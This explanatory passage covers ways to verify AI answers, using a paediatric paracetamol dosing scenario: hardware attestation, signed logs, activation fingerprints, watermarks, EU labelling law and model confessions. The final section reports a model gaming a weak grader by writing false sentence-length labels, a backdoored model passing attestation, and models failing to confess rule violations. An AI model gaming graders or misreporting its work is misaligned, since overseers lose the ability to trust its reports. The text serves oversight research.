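The design is meant to keep user data and weights secret. The loader is the same whatever model it runs, so its measurement would be the same for MedModel 3 and for a cheaper substitute. To show the nurse which model answered, the loader would also have to hash the weights it decrypts and sign that hash together with the question and the answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that existing hardware can attest that the expected model has been loaded. It adds that current versions are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

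The hospital must also find out what the expected value stands for. In Anthropic's design, the key server decides which software to trust, although the company is exploring ways for outsiders to validate the code and run their own key servers. Apple goes further with *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple enters the measurement of every production release in a public append-only log and publishes the software within 90 days. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurement matches a log entry can read it. To run a version that secretly kept users' data, Apple would have to enter it in the log, where researchers could later examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools the company has since released for this.

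A match shows that the published software ran, but that software may contain bugs that researchers have not found yet. Attackers with physical access to a server may also be able to extract its secrets or bypass its protections. Apple says it guards against this by taking images of the components before sealing each server, fitting a tamper switch, and routing requests so that nobody can direct a particular user's data to a compromised machine.

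More providers may follow Apple. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70% confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

### Receipts and append-only logs

Unlike an attestation, which describes a machine, a receipt describes one answer. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) lists what a record of an AI decision should contain. For the paracetamol answer, the record would include the system and its version, the data that informed the answer (the nurse's question and the formulary), the settings and constraints in force, the output (300 milligrams), the time, and a signature over all of these.

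VAP is an Internet-Draft by one author that proposes a way to combine existing protocols and defines none of its own. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which hosts such drafts, warns that they may change or disappear at any time and that people should cite them only as work in progress. The same warning applies to Flores's seal and *AI Attestation Receipts*, and none of the three is an adopted standard.

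A signature protects the nurse's receipt, but it doesn't prevent the provider from deleting its own copy or showing an investigator only the favourable records. Kamimura therefore wants the records in an append-only log built on a Merkle tree. The log must support inclusion proofs, like the one for the third answer in the earlier example, which show that a record is in the log. It must also support consistency proofs, which show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing earlier records.

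Suppose the log holds four answers at noon, with root R₄, and eight in the evening, with root R₈. The provider gives an auditor the joint hash X of the four new answers, and the auditor checks that H(R₄, X) = R₈. If the assistant recommended 800 milligrams in the morning and someone changed the entry to 300 in the afternoon, the first half of the tree would no longer have the root R₄ and the check would fail.

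This only works if the auditor still has R₄ from noon. Kamimura suggests that operators regularly publish the root somewhere beyond their control, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain. An operator who does this daily could still rewrite the current day's entries before publishing the next root. An operator could also keep two logs and show one to the hospital and the other to the regulator. Each would pass its own consistency checks. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, faced the same problem. Its engineers designed ways for users to compare the roots they had seen, but Kamimura notes that these never came into wide use.

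Contrary to the draft's claim, numbering the records can't prove that a log is complete. A gap in the numbers reveals a missing record only if that record once had a number. If the provider answers a question without logging it, the next logged answer takes the next number and leaves no gap. Receipts solve part of this problem. A nurse who has receipt 5,012 can demand proof that it is in the log, and can refuse to use an answer without a receipt. But when the provider uses the model internally, no outsider holds a receipt.

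Logs also don't show whether an entry was false when it was recorded. If the provider ran a cheaper model and recorded "MedModel 3", the log will preserve the false entry. Kamimura suggests combining logs with attestation, so that the record comes from software whose measurement someone has checked. The framework explicitly excludes whether the recorded decision was correct.

Medical records raise another difficulty because patients may have a right to deletion, which an append-only log doesn't allow. Kamimura's solution is to log only a hash and keep the record elsewhere. Because doses are easy to guess, the hash would need to include a random string, as in the commitment scheme.

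### Identifiers for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the system could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications, any incidents involving it, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The proposal is based on aviation, where an identifier refers to one aircraft and also leads to information about others of the same type.

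The hospital could use such an identifier to check whether anyone had certified MedModel 3 for children's doses. After a harmful dose, investigators would know whom to ask. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers most worthwhile for systems that can have large effects, such as those that make financial transactions. But an identifier is easy to copy. Unless a signature or an attestation ties it to the system that answered, someone could present a cheaper model under MedModel 3's identifier and certifications.

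### Why the same question can get different answers

The most direct way to check an answer is to run the same model on the same question and compare the answers, but they often differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one input 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The runs produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely next token, with no deliberate randomness.

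The cause is the rounding described earlier, which depends on the order of addition. That order can change with the number of requests a graphics processor is handling at once, the type of chip, the software version and the way several chips share the work. The resulting errors are tiny and usually have no effect. But if "give" has a score of 12.001 and "administer" has 12.000, a small error can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply may then differ because each later token depends on the earlier ones. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and other customers' requests can influence which parts those are.

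Engineers can remove much of this variation with software that always adds in the same order. The verifier can then require an exact match when the hardware and software are identical. Karvonen and colleagues expect providers to keep using a mix of chips and programs, so checks will have to tolerate some differences.

The verifier can feed the question and the provider's finished reply through the model in a single pass, as DeepProve does, instead of generating its own reply. It compares its computation with the provider's at each position, and an early difference doesn't prevent it from comparing later ones. A single pass is faster than generating a reply token by token, often by a factor of three to five according to Karvonen and colleagues.

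### Fingerprints of the computation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a small part of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Saving the whole final layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model would take 8,192 bytes per token. TOPLOC saves only the 128 largest of the layer's 4,096 values, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. A value near zero may be the difference between two almost equal numbers, so it may be mostly error.

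The verifier needs both the positions and the sizes of these values, and TOPLOC stores them together as a polynomial. For example, if position 1 holds 5 and position 3 holds 9, the line y = 2x + 3 passes through both points, and the provider stores only the coefficients 2 and 3. The verifier reruns the model, finds the positions of the largest values, and uses the line to calculate the provider's values at those positions. Storing 128 points takes 128 coefficients, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

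Computers store floating-point numbers in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a string of digits. The tolerance comes from experiments in which Ong and colleagues counted how many of the 128 exponents differed between the provider's run and the rerun, first for honest runs on different chips and software, and then for altered runs.

| Comparison | Differing exponents out of 128 |
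|---|---|
| Same model, different chips or software (worst case) | 28 |
| Highest number the check accepts | 38 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos (closest case) | 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty (closest case) | 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement (closest case) | 95 |
| Different model (closest case) | 125 |

The method also limited how far the digits could differ, which let it detect runs at lower precision. In these tests it accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. It added 0.26 milliseconds of work per token for the provider.

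The perfect score applies to fairly crude changes. Ong and colleagues say that slight retraining or a minor change to the instructions would be much harder to detect, and that 8-bit and 16-bit inference differ by only a small margin. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold fails for such small changes, but they got much better results from the same fingerprints in experiments where they fitted a separate detector for each setting.

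A provider can also cheat without changing the fingerprint. It can write the reply with a cheaper model, run the finished text through MedModel 3 once, and save the activations from that run. The fingerprint will match because MedModel 3 did process the text, although it didn't write it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Karvonen and colleagues, whose fingerprinting method has the same gap, argue that the provider gains little because it still has to run the correct model. But by their own figures, a single pass is several times faster than writing the reply, so the saving could be worthwhile.

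*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check outputs from untrusted computers that were helping to train a reasoning model. Validators could check a batch of outputs up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated it. The computers' owners were rewarded for valid batches and penalized for invalid ones, and since they didn't know which batches the validators would pick, they had an incentive to be honest on all of them. The project also checked separately how the computers had chosen their tokens, which TOPLOC's fingerprints can't show.

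### The reply as its own evidence

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, examines how the provider chose each token and needs no fingerprint. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, a number that determines all the random draws. At each position, the model scores the candidate tokens, and the software adds a random amount to each score and selects the token with the highest total. Because the verifier uses the same seed, it adds the same amounts.

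| Candidate | Model's score | Random amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 250 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 800 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Here the verifier would choose "300". If the provider's reply contains "250" instead, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain, but for "800" the gap is 4.9, which rounding almost certainly can't explain. In practice, over 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

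A provider has little room to cheat when the verifier has the seed. Without it, the verifier can only measure how surprising the reply is on average. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider running a compressed model can defeat that test by adjusting the randomness until the average looks right, but Token-DiFR still caught the compressed model.

To set the threshold, the verifier collects gaps from honest runs on trusted machines, and flags a batch of tokens only if its average gap is unusually large. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance with at most 1% false alarms. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4 bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's stored record of earlier tokens was compressed. One of the three models varied more between types of chip, and for that model the basic method couldn't reliably detect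 a small increase in randomness, although other ways of combining the gaps could.

This makes Token-DiFR better suited to judging a service than a single answer. A compressed model often writes the same tokens as the original, and the nurse's short reply may be one of those cases. But an auditor who collects a few thousand tokens can learn a lot about how the provider runs its service, including its honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. They also cite tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies matched the reference version only 61 to 72% of the time on rough statistics about tool use.

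For open models, customers can already spot-check providers by requesting replies with randomness turned off, which need no shared seed. A dishonest provider could pass by serving the proper model only for such requests. To check ordinary replies, customers need the provider to accept their seeds and disclose how it chooses tokens.

### Opening the trace on request

LambdaClass's *CommitLLM*, developed with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, combines ideas from proofs and recomputation. The provider runs an open model on its usual hardware and returns a receipt that commits the provider to its record of the computation. If a customer challenges an answer, the provider reveals the parts of the record the customer requests, and the customer checks them on an ordinary processor.

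Most of the checking uses a variant of Freivalds' shortcut. In the earlier version, the verifier chose a random vector after the provider had committed to a result. Here the verifier chooses the vector in advance and keeps it secret, so it has to do the slow step, multiplying the vector by the weights, only once. Suppose the weights are [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the secret vector is (1, 2). The verifier multiplies the vector by the weights and stores the result, (7, 10). Later the provider claims that the input (5, 7) gave the output (19, 43). The verifier computes 1 × 19 + 2 × 43 = 105 from the output and 7 × 5 + 10 × 7 = 105 from the input, and accepts because the two match.

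The customer can't publish the vector as evidence because it has to stay secret. To repeat the check, a court would need its own secret vector and a provider that still had the record. A proof file can be published, and a court could check it without a secret vector or the provider's record.

The tested models store their weights as 8-bit whole numbers, so the checks on the large matrix products are exact. For the attention step, which uses floating-point arithmetic, the verifier recomputes the result and allows for rounding. On two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, more than 99.8% of the recomputed values were within one step of the provider's on the 8-bit scale, and the largest difference was nine steps. A cheating provider might be able to hide small changes within that tolerance.

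Recording the computation slows generation by 12 to 14%, not counting the extra work of producing the commitment. The provider also has to store the records for as long as customers may challenge them. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a routine check covers ten layers and takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, while a full check takes about 10 milliseconds per token. Routine checks only sample the computation on the earlier text, so they provide only statistical assurance about it. The software is still a prototype.

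### When the weights are secret

TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the model's weights, and CommitLLM requires the verifier to have processed them beforehand. These methods suit open models and companies checking their own servers. If MedModel 3 is closed, the hospital can't run any of these checks itself.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests combining a commitment for every answer, which takes little computation, with a proof for a few answers, which takes much more. The provider publishes a hash of its weights. With each reply, it returns a commitment to the scores the model gave at each choice, which requires storing only about 1 KB per token. Auditors send questions as if they were ordinary customers and identify themselves only after they have the reply and the commitment. The provider must then prove that the committed scores are consistent with the published model. Since it can't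 recognise auditors in advance, it can't reserve the published model for them. If it substitutes another model on 1% of requests and a proof always exposes the substitution, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

Alternatively, an independent auditor could hold the weights under strict controls, and the hospital would trust the auditor's report.

### Where the trust goes

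The table compares the three mechanisms with full cryptographic proofs.

| | Attested hardware | Signed receipts and logs | Recomputation and fingerprints | Cryptographic proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The chip maker, the data centre's operator and whoever approves the software | Whoever writes the entries, and an outside party that keeps old roots | Whoever reruns the model and sets the tolerance | Whoever vouches for the fingerprint, and the authors of the checking software |
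| Who needs the weights | The protected server | Only the provider | The provider and the checker | Only the provider, if the proof hides them |
| Cost | 3 to 15% of throughput in tests on one chip | A signature and a few hashes per answer | From almost nothing to about 14% for the provider, plus reruns of a sample | About 40 to 90 times normal inference |
| What the checker sees | Measurements of the software | Hashes, or full records in an audit | The question, the reply and sometimes parts of the computation | The question, the reply and the proof |
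| What remains unproved | That the approved software has no faults | That entries are true and that none is missing | Small changes and, with fingerprints alone, which model wrote the text | That the floating-point model would give the same reply |

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that attestation moves the problem of trust without solving it: "The trust anchor shifts from the artifact to the attestor." In their example, an attacker takes over a company's training computers and produces a model with a hidden backdoor. The model comes with a valid attestation because the compromised system signs it. Nobody can expose the fraud by repeating the training, since even two uncompromised runs produce different weights.

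The argument is about training and is weaker for single answers. Recomputation can check inference within a known tolerance, so an auditor with the weights could catch a false attestation about the paracetamol dose. Moving trust from the provider to the chip maker can also be an improvement in itself. The provider saves money by substituting a cheaper model and the chip maker gains nothing from it, so a hospital has good reason to trust the chip maker more.

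Rival governments checking each other's data centres don't have that option. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that security features built into AI chips could offer the most detailed view of what the chips do, but that these features have severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. It recommends several independent layers of verification, including devices that monitor network traffic and protection for whistleblowers.

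*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that is meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. Simple devices on one side's network cables would record the traffic and give the other side only signed hashes of it. The other side would later pick random samples, and an isolated set of computers would rerun them and disclose only an agreed result. The samples don't have to catch every violation, because a government that wants to cheat secretly is deterred once the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds what it hopes to gain. The deterrent is weaker if the cheater can blame a malfunction. A failed comparison could come from cheating, a flipped bit or a bug in the checking software, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on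 how to investigate failures.

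## The case for marking content with its origin

Receipts and proofs help people who deal with the provider directly, but most people see AI output after someone has copied it. Suppose the hospital has its assistant write a leaflet on paracetamol for parents, with a picture of a dosing syringe. One parent forwards the file to a group chat, and another pastes two paragraphs into a forum. The forum's readers have no account with the provider and no receipt. Supporters of content marking conclude that the mark must stay with the content when it is copied and that anyone should be able to read it.

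A mark of origin says only that a certain tool made or changed the content, but it can reach everyone who sees that content. If MedModel 3 turned out to miscalculate doses, for example, the hospital could search its files for everything marked with the model's name. Marks also help people who train models. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) points out that synthetic text is often worse training material than human text, so developers want to find it and leave it out.

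### Content Credentials

The best-known format for files is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that supports it would mark the syringe picture in five steps.

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. One might give the time of creation and another the tool. A dedicated field records that an AI system did the work.
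2. It hashes the picture and adds the hash as a further assertion, so nobody can move the statements to a different picture unnoticed.
3. It wraps the assertions into a single record, which the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls a claim. The claim includes hashes of the assertions.
4. It signs the claim with the signer's private key. The signature normally points to the software or device and not to the person using it, although optional extensions can add a name.
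5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and usually embeds this in the file.

A parent's viewing program can then check the hashes and the signature to detect any later change to the picture or the statements.

Content Credentials can also record a file's history. When a designer places the picture in the leaflet, the layout program lists it as an ingredient, copies its manifest into the leaflet's, and signs the result. After several such steps, the manifests form a branching record of the file's sources. However, the parent's program can't recheck the picture's hash, because the leaflet usually doesn't contain the original picture file. The layout program has to check the hash when the designer adds the picture and record the outcome, so the parent relies on the latest signer for the earlier steps.

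The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture with a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop goes unrecorded. C2PA says the next supporting program to sign the picture implicitly vouches for the crop.

A forger could sign false statements with a new key, so viewing programs check the signer against a list of trusted signers. A white paper from C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for time-stamp authorities, which confirm when a signature was made. Without that confirmation, someone with a leaked key could backdate new signatures to when the key was still good. But being on the list doesn't make a signer's statements true. For example, a trusted camera pointed at a screen showing an AI picture would correctly sign the resulting image as a photograph.

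A more common problem is that the manifest can disappear. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove it and offers a backup that uses an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find a copy of the manifest in online storage. If a parent photographs the leaflet, the watermark may survive in the photo and lead to that copy. The backup works only while someone maintains the storage.

### Watermarks in plain text

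The two paragraphs in the forum are not in a file that could hold a manifest, so a mark in plain text like this has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method adds such a mark as the model writes each token.

1. The software hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which might hold a quarter of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
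3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. Suppose the model finds "give" and "administer" equally likely, and only "give" is green. The chance of "give" rises from 50% to 88%, and the reader notices nothing. The bonus has much less effect when the model is almost certain. If "300" has a 99.9% chance and is red, while a wrong figure has a 0.1% chance and is green, the chance of the wrong figure rises only to 0.7%, but a hospital might not accept a sevenfold increase in dosing errors in exchange for a watermark.

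To detect the mark, a program recreates the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. It needs the hash function and the generator, but not the model. Since each list depends only on the previous token, the program can also work on an excerpt. It then calculates

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p)),

where g is the number of green tokens, p is the green list's share of the vocabulary, and T is the length of the text in tokens. The score says how far the count lies above what chance would produce, measured in standard deviations.

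Suppose the forum post has 200 tokens, the green list holds 25% of the vocabulary, and the program counts 90 green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists would average 0.25 × 200 = 50 green tokens. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1, so z = (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. Under a normal distribution, a score this high would occur by chance in about one in 31 billion texts.

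Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which in theory wrongly flags three human texts in 100,000. They tested the method on 500 passages of 200 tokens, written by a small model with half of the vocabulary green. It detected 98.4% of the passages, including all of those in the less predictable three quarters of the sample. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, and in many of these the model had repeated human text from its training almost word for word.

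*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the theoretical rate of false alarms is too low. One reason is that the bell curve only approximates the true odds. For 90 green tokens out of 200, an exact calculation gives a probability of about one in 1.5 billion, which is 20 times the bell curve estimate but still negligible.

Repetition can cause larger errors, because the formula treats every token as an independent draw even though the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. If "kg" is green after "per", a leaflet written by a pharmacist that says "per kg" 30 times gets 30 green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. Because the formula's assumption can fail, a detector's real error rate has to be measured on the kind of text it will check, including human-written dosing leaflets.

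### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, doesn't use the bonus and leaves the model's scores unchanged. It chooses each token through a small tournament. In a simple version, the software draws four candidates from the model's normal distribution, possibly with repeats. A secret key and the preceding tokens assign each token a random 0 or 1 for each round. The software pairs the candidates, the higher number in each pair wins, and a coin flip settles ties. The two winners then meet in the final round. Chosen tokens therefore tend to have more 1s than chance would give, and a detector with the key can measure the excess.

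When the model is 99.9% sure of "300", all four candidates will almost always be "300", so "300" wins regardless of the numbers the key assigns. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, so the chance of the wrong dose stays at 0.1%. Nature Asia's summary of the research paper calls this the non-distortionary mode. A distortionary mode makes the mark stronger but slightly lowers quality.

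In published tests on several publicly available models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than earlier watermarks. Google also compared about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Google measured quality by how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings showed no loss of quality in the non-distortionary mode.

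The Gemini experiment is good evidence that users don't mind the watermark. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because many users would give a thumbs-up to a fluent answer with the wrong dose. It also measured quality rather than detection, so it provides little evidence about how often the detector finds marked text after people have edited and shared it.

Google built its SynthID text watermark into Gemini in 2024 and released the code that October. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, July 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners. Google also uses the name SynthID for its image, audio and video watermarks, so the partnerships may not involve text. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI content.

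### How marks get lost

Signed metadata and watermarks have different weaknesses, which is the main argument for using both. Metadata is stored alongside the content, and according to Mondaq, it can get lost when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file. A watermark is embedded in the content, so it survives copying, but it works only if there is enough content to carry it.

| What happens to the leaflet | Signed metadata | Watermark in the text |
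|---|---|---|
| A parent forwards the file unchanged | Intact | Intact |
| A website converts the file to another format | Often lost | Intact |
| Someone pastes a long passage into a forum | Lost | Usually detectable |
| Someone pastes one short sentence | Lost | Too little text |
| Someone rewrites or translates the text | Lost if the text leaves the file | Weak or gone |
| Someone changes 300 to 800 in the file | The check fails | Intact, with no sign of the change |

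The nurse's original answer falls in the fourth row. In a five-token reply with a quarter of the vocabulary green, the score would be only 3.9, just below the threshold, even if every token were green. There is also little room for a mark, since any competent source would give the dose in much the same words.

Light editing does little harm to the watermark in a long text. In a strict version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, half of the vocabulary is green and the model never uses a red token. If someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens out of 1,000 in the most damaging way, the watermark's z-score is still about 6.3. A thorough rewrite, however, replaces most of the word choices that carried the signal.

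This robustness has a drawback, as the last row of the table shows. Changing a single number barely affects the score, so the watermark would still attribute the leaflet to MedModel 3, although the model never recommended 800 milligrams. A fragile mark that breaks when anyone changes the text is more useful for checking the dose. Someone could also make a human text appear to come from the model by copying a mark onto it or imitating the mark's pattern.

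### When there is no mark

A reader who finds no mark can't conclude that a person wrote the text. The model may not mark its output, the text may be too short, or someone may have removed the mark, on purpose or by accident. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe", because using them is optional.

A missing mark is stronger evidence that a person wrote a text when a larger share of AI texts still carry marks. Suppose a parents' group shares 200 leaflets, of which AI systems wrote 100, and a detector can find marks in 60 of those. Of the 140 unmarked leaflets, 40 came from AI, so the chance that an unmarked leaflet came from AI is 29%, compared with 50% before the check. If 98 of the 100 AI leaflets had kept their marks, the chance would be only 2%. Wide adoption would thus make missing marks informative too, but only among content whose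 makers had no reason to remove the marks, so these figures would mislead someone looking for deliberate fakes.

Openness also makes watermark detectors less secure. The case for marking depends on anyone being able to read the mark, but anyone who can run a detector freely can keep altering a text until the detector no longer responds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector can be public or run behind a provider's online service, which can limit the number of requests. With the online service, readers again depend on the provider to tell them whether its model wrote the text. Content Credentials avoid this problem because checking a signature doesn't help anyone forge one.

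### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes marking compulsory and divides the work between providers, who offer AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* summarise the main duties. Providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, pictures, sound and video, and make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, and label AI text on matters of public interest if it has had no human review or editorial control.

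These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. This transitional period, which has now ended, covered only marking, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Content from before 2 August needs no label. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026).

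The hospital's leaflet shows how the duties differ. MedModel 3's provider must mark the text in a machine-readable form. The hospital must add a visible label if it publishes the leaflet without proper review, since public health is a matter of public interest. If a pharmacist reviews the substance and the hospital takes editorial responsibility, the leaflet needs no visible label, but checking only spelling and grammar isn't enough. A text without a visible label may therefore be AI text that a person has reviewed.

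The Act leaves the choice of technique open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, fills in the details. Following it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November 2026, the Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

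Under the code, no single technique is good enough for most content, so pictures, sound, video and text inside files such as PDFs need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name a metadata format, though IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA's meets the criteria. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The code only encourages including the names of the system and the provider, and the model's version is optional, so a mark could meet the code without naming MedModel 3.

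Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, so the nurse's short answer would have none. According to the code, text watermarks may be less reliable than others, and for now providers can restrict text detectors to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The parents in the forum might therefore be unable to check the pasted paragraphs. This restriction is probably a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it sacrifices much of the original promise that anyone could read the mark.

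Other detectors must be free for ordinary use, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. They must also be open to the public wherever the public may see the content. On request, they must provide a signed result with a hash of the content and the time of the check, so a newspaper could later prove what the detector reported.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They could use a shared detection service or put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost would also reduce false alarms. If a checker had to try 100 separate text detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of three in 100,000, about 0.3% of human texts would trigger at least one. In a million human posts, about 3,000 would be falsely flagged, compared with 30 from a single detector.

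Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* reports that China, South Korea, India and some US states have also begun to develop or enforce labelling rules. China's measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users whether content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or only suspected of being AI-generated.

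California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower. As passed, it applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, and covers pictures, video and sound but not text. Those providers must embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027. The act would require a mark on the syringe picture but not on the dosing instructions beside it.

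### A perfect mark

Suppose engineers solve all of these problems, so that every AI system marks its output, nobody can remove or forge a mark, and every program records each edit accurately. A parent who opens the leaflet would then learn that MedModel 3 wrote the text on a certain day, that an image generator drew the syringe, and that a designer at the hospital changed the layout and shortened a paragraph. The parent could also see whether anyone had changed the dose after the hospital published the leaflet.

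All of this would still be true if MedModel 3 had originally written 800 milligrams. C2PA states that provenance alone can't show whether content is true, accurate or factual. A human origin doesn't make a dose safe either, since pharmacists also make mistakes.

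## The case for having models report their reasoning and limits

Suppose the children's formulary fails to load, and MedModel 3 answers the nurse from memory with a dose of 300 milligrams. A proof would show that MedModel 3 produced the answer, and a receipt would preserve it, but the nurse wouldn't learn from either that the formulary had failed to load. The log of tool calls would show the failed request, but someone would have to check it. Other problems don't appear in a log. For example, the model may have given 250 milligrams almost the same probability, or skipped an instruction to ask about liver disease. Supporters of self-reports argue that the model is the only practical source for much of this information, and that it can report it in a sentence, which adds only a few dozen tokens to the answer.

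Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also make a technical argument in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. They point out that a model reporting on its own answer uses the same weights that produced it. The model can also draw on the intermediate values of that computation, including those never expressed in words, whereas an outside monitor usually sees only text. The researchers leave open how much this improves the reports.

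A report can take several forms:

- Visible reasoning, or a summary of it, such as "15 mg per kg × 20 kg = 300 mg".
- Stated confidence, such as "90%".
- Abstention, in which the model declines to answer and perhaps refers the nurse to a pharmacist.
- An account of faults, written after the answer, such as "The formulary didn't load, so this dose is from memory".

Visible reasoning is the most familiar form, and it lets the nurse spot a wrong weight or a multiplication error. Researchers separately dispute, and test in experiments, whether it reflects what produced the answer. In the other forms, the model makes narrower claims, which are easier to score, so developers can train it to make them accurately.

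### Rewarding an honest account of faults

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The grader, often another model, makes mistakes, so an answer that only looks right can score as well as a correct one. A model would lose points if its answer admitted to a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty.

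1. The model answers, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, judges whether it followed each, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

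A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns more by admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

The model could also try to fool the second grader. Barak and colleagues answer with an example in which a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick therefore has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a denial might again succeed half the time, but the model can support an admission by pointing to the trick in its code. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than denying it. The argument works best for deliberate shortcuts, where the model has evidence to offer.

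OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how common violations were. If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, it left 8.8% of its violations unreported, but if it did so in a tenth of them, it left 44% unreported. Even then, a clean report would be some evidence that the model had complied. If the model never confessed falsely, 1,000 answers would produce 944 clean reports, 900 for answers without a violation and 44 for answers with one. About 4.7% of clean reports would therefore hide a violation, compared with a 10% rate of violations across all answers.

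In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right. These labels were in effect false inspection tags, and they misled the grader more often as training went on. Over the same period, the confessions improved until they reported almost every failure. A single wrong count is easy to point out and confirm, even for a grader that can't reliably check a whole letter.

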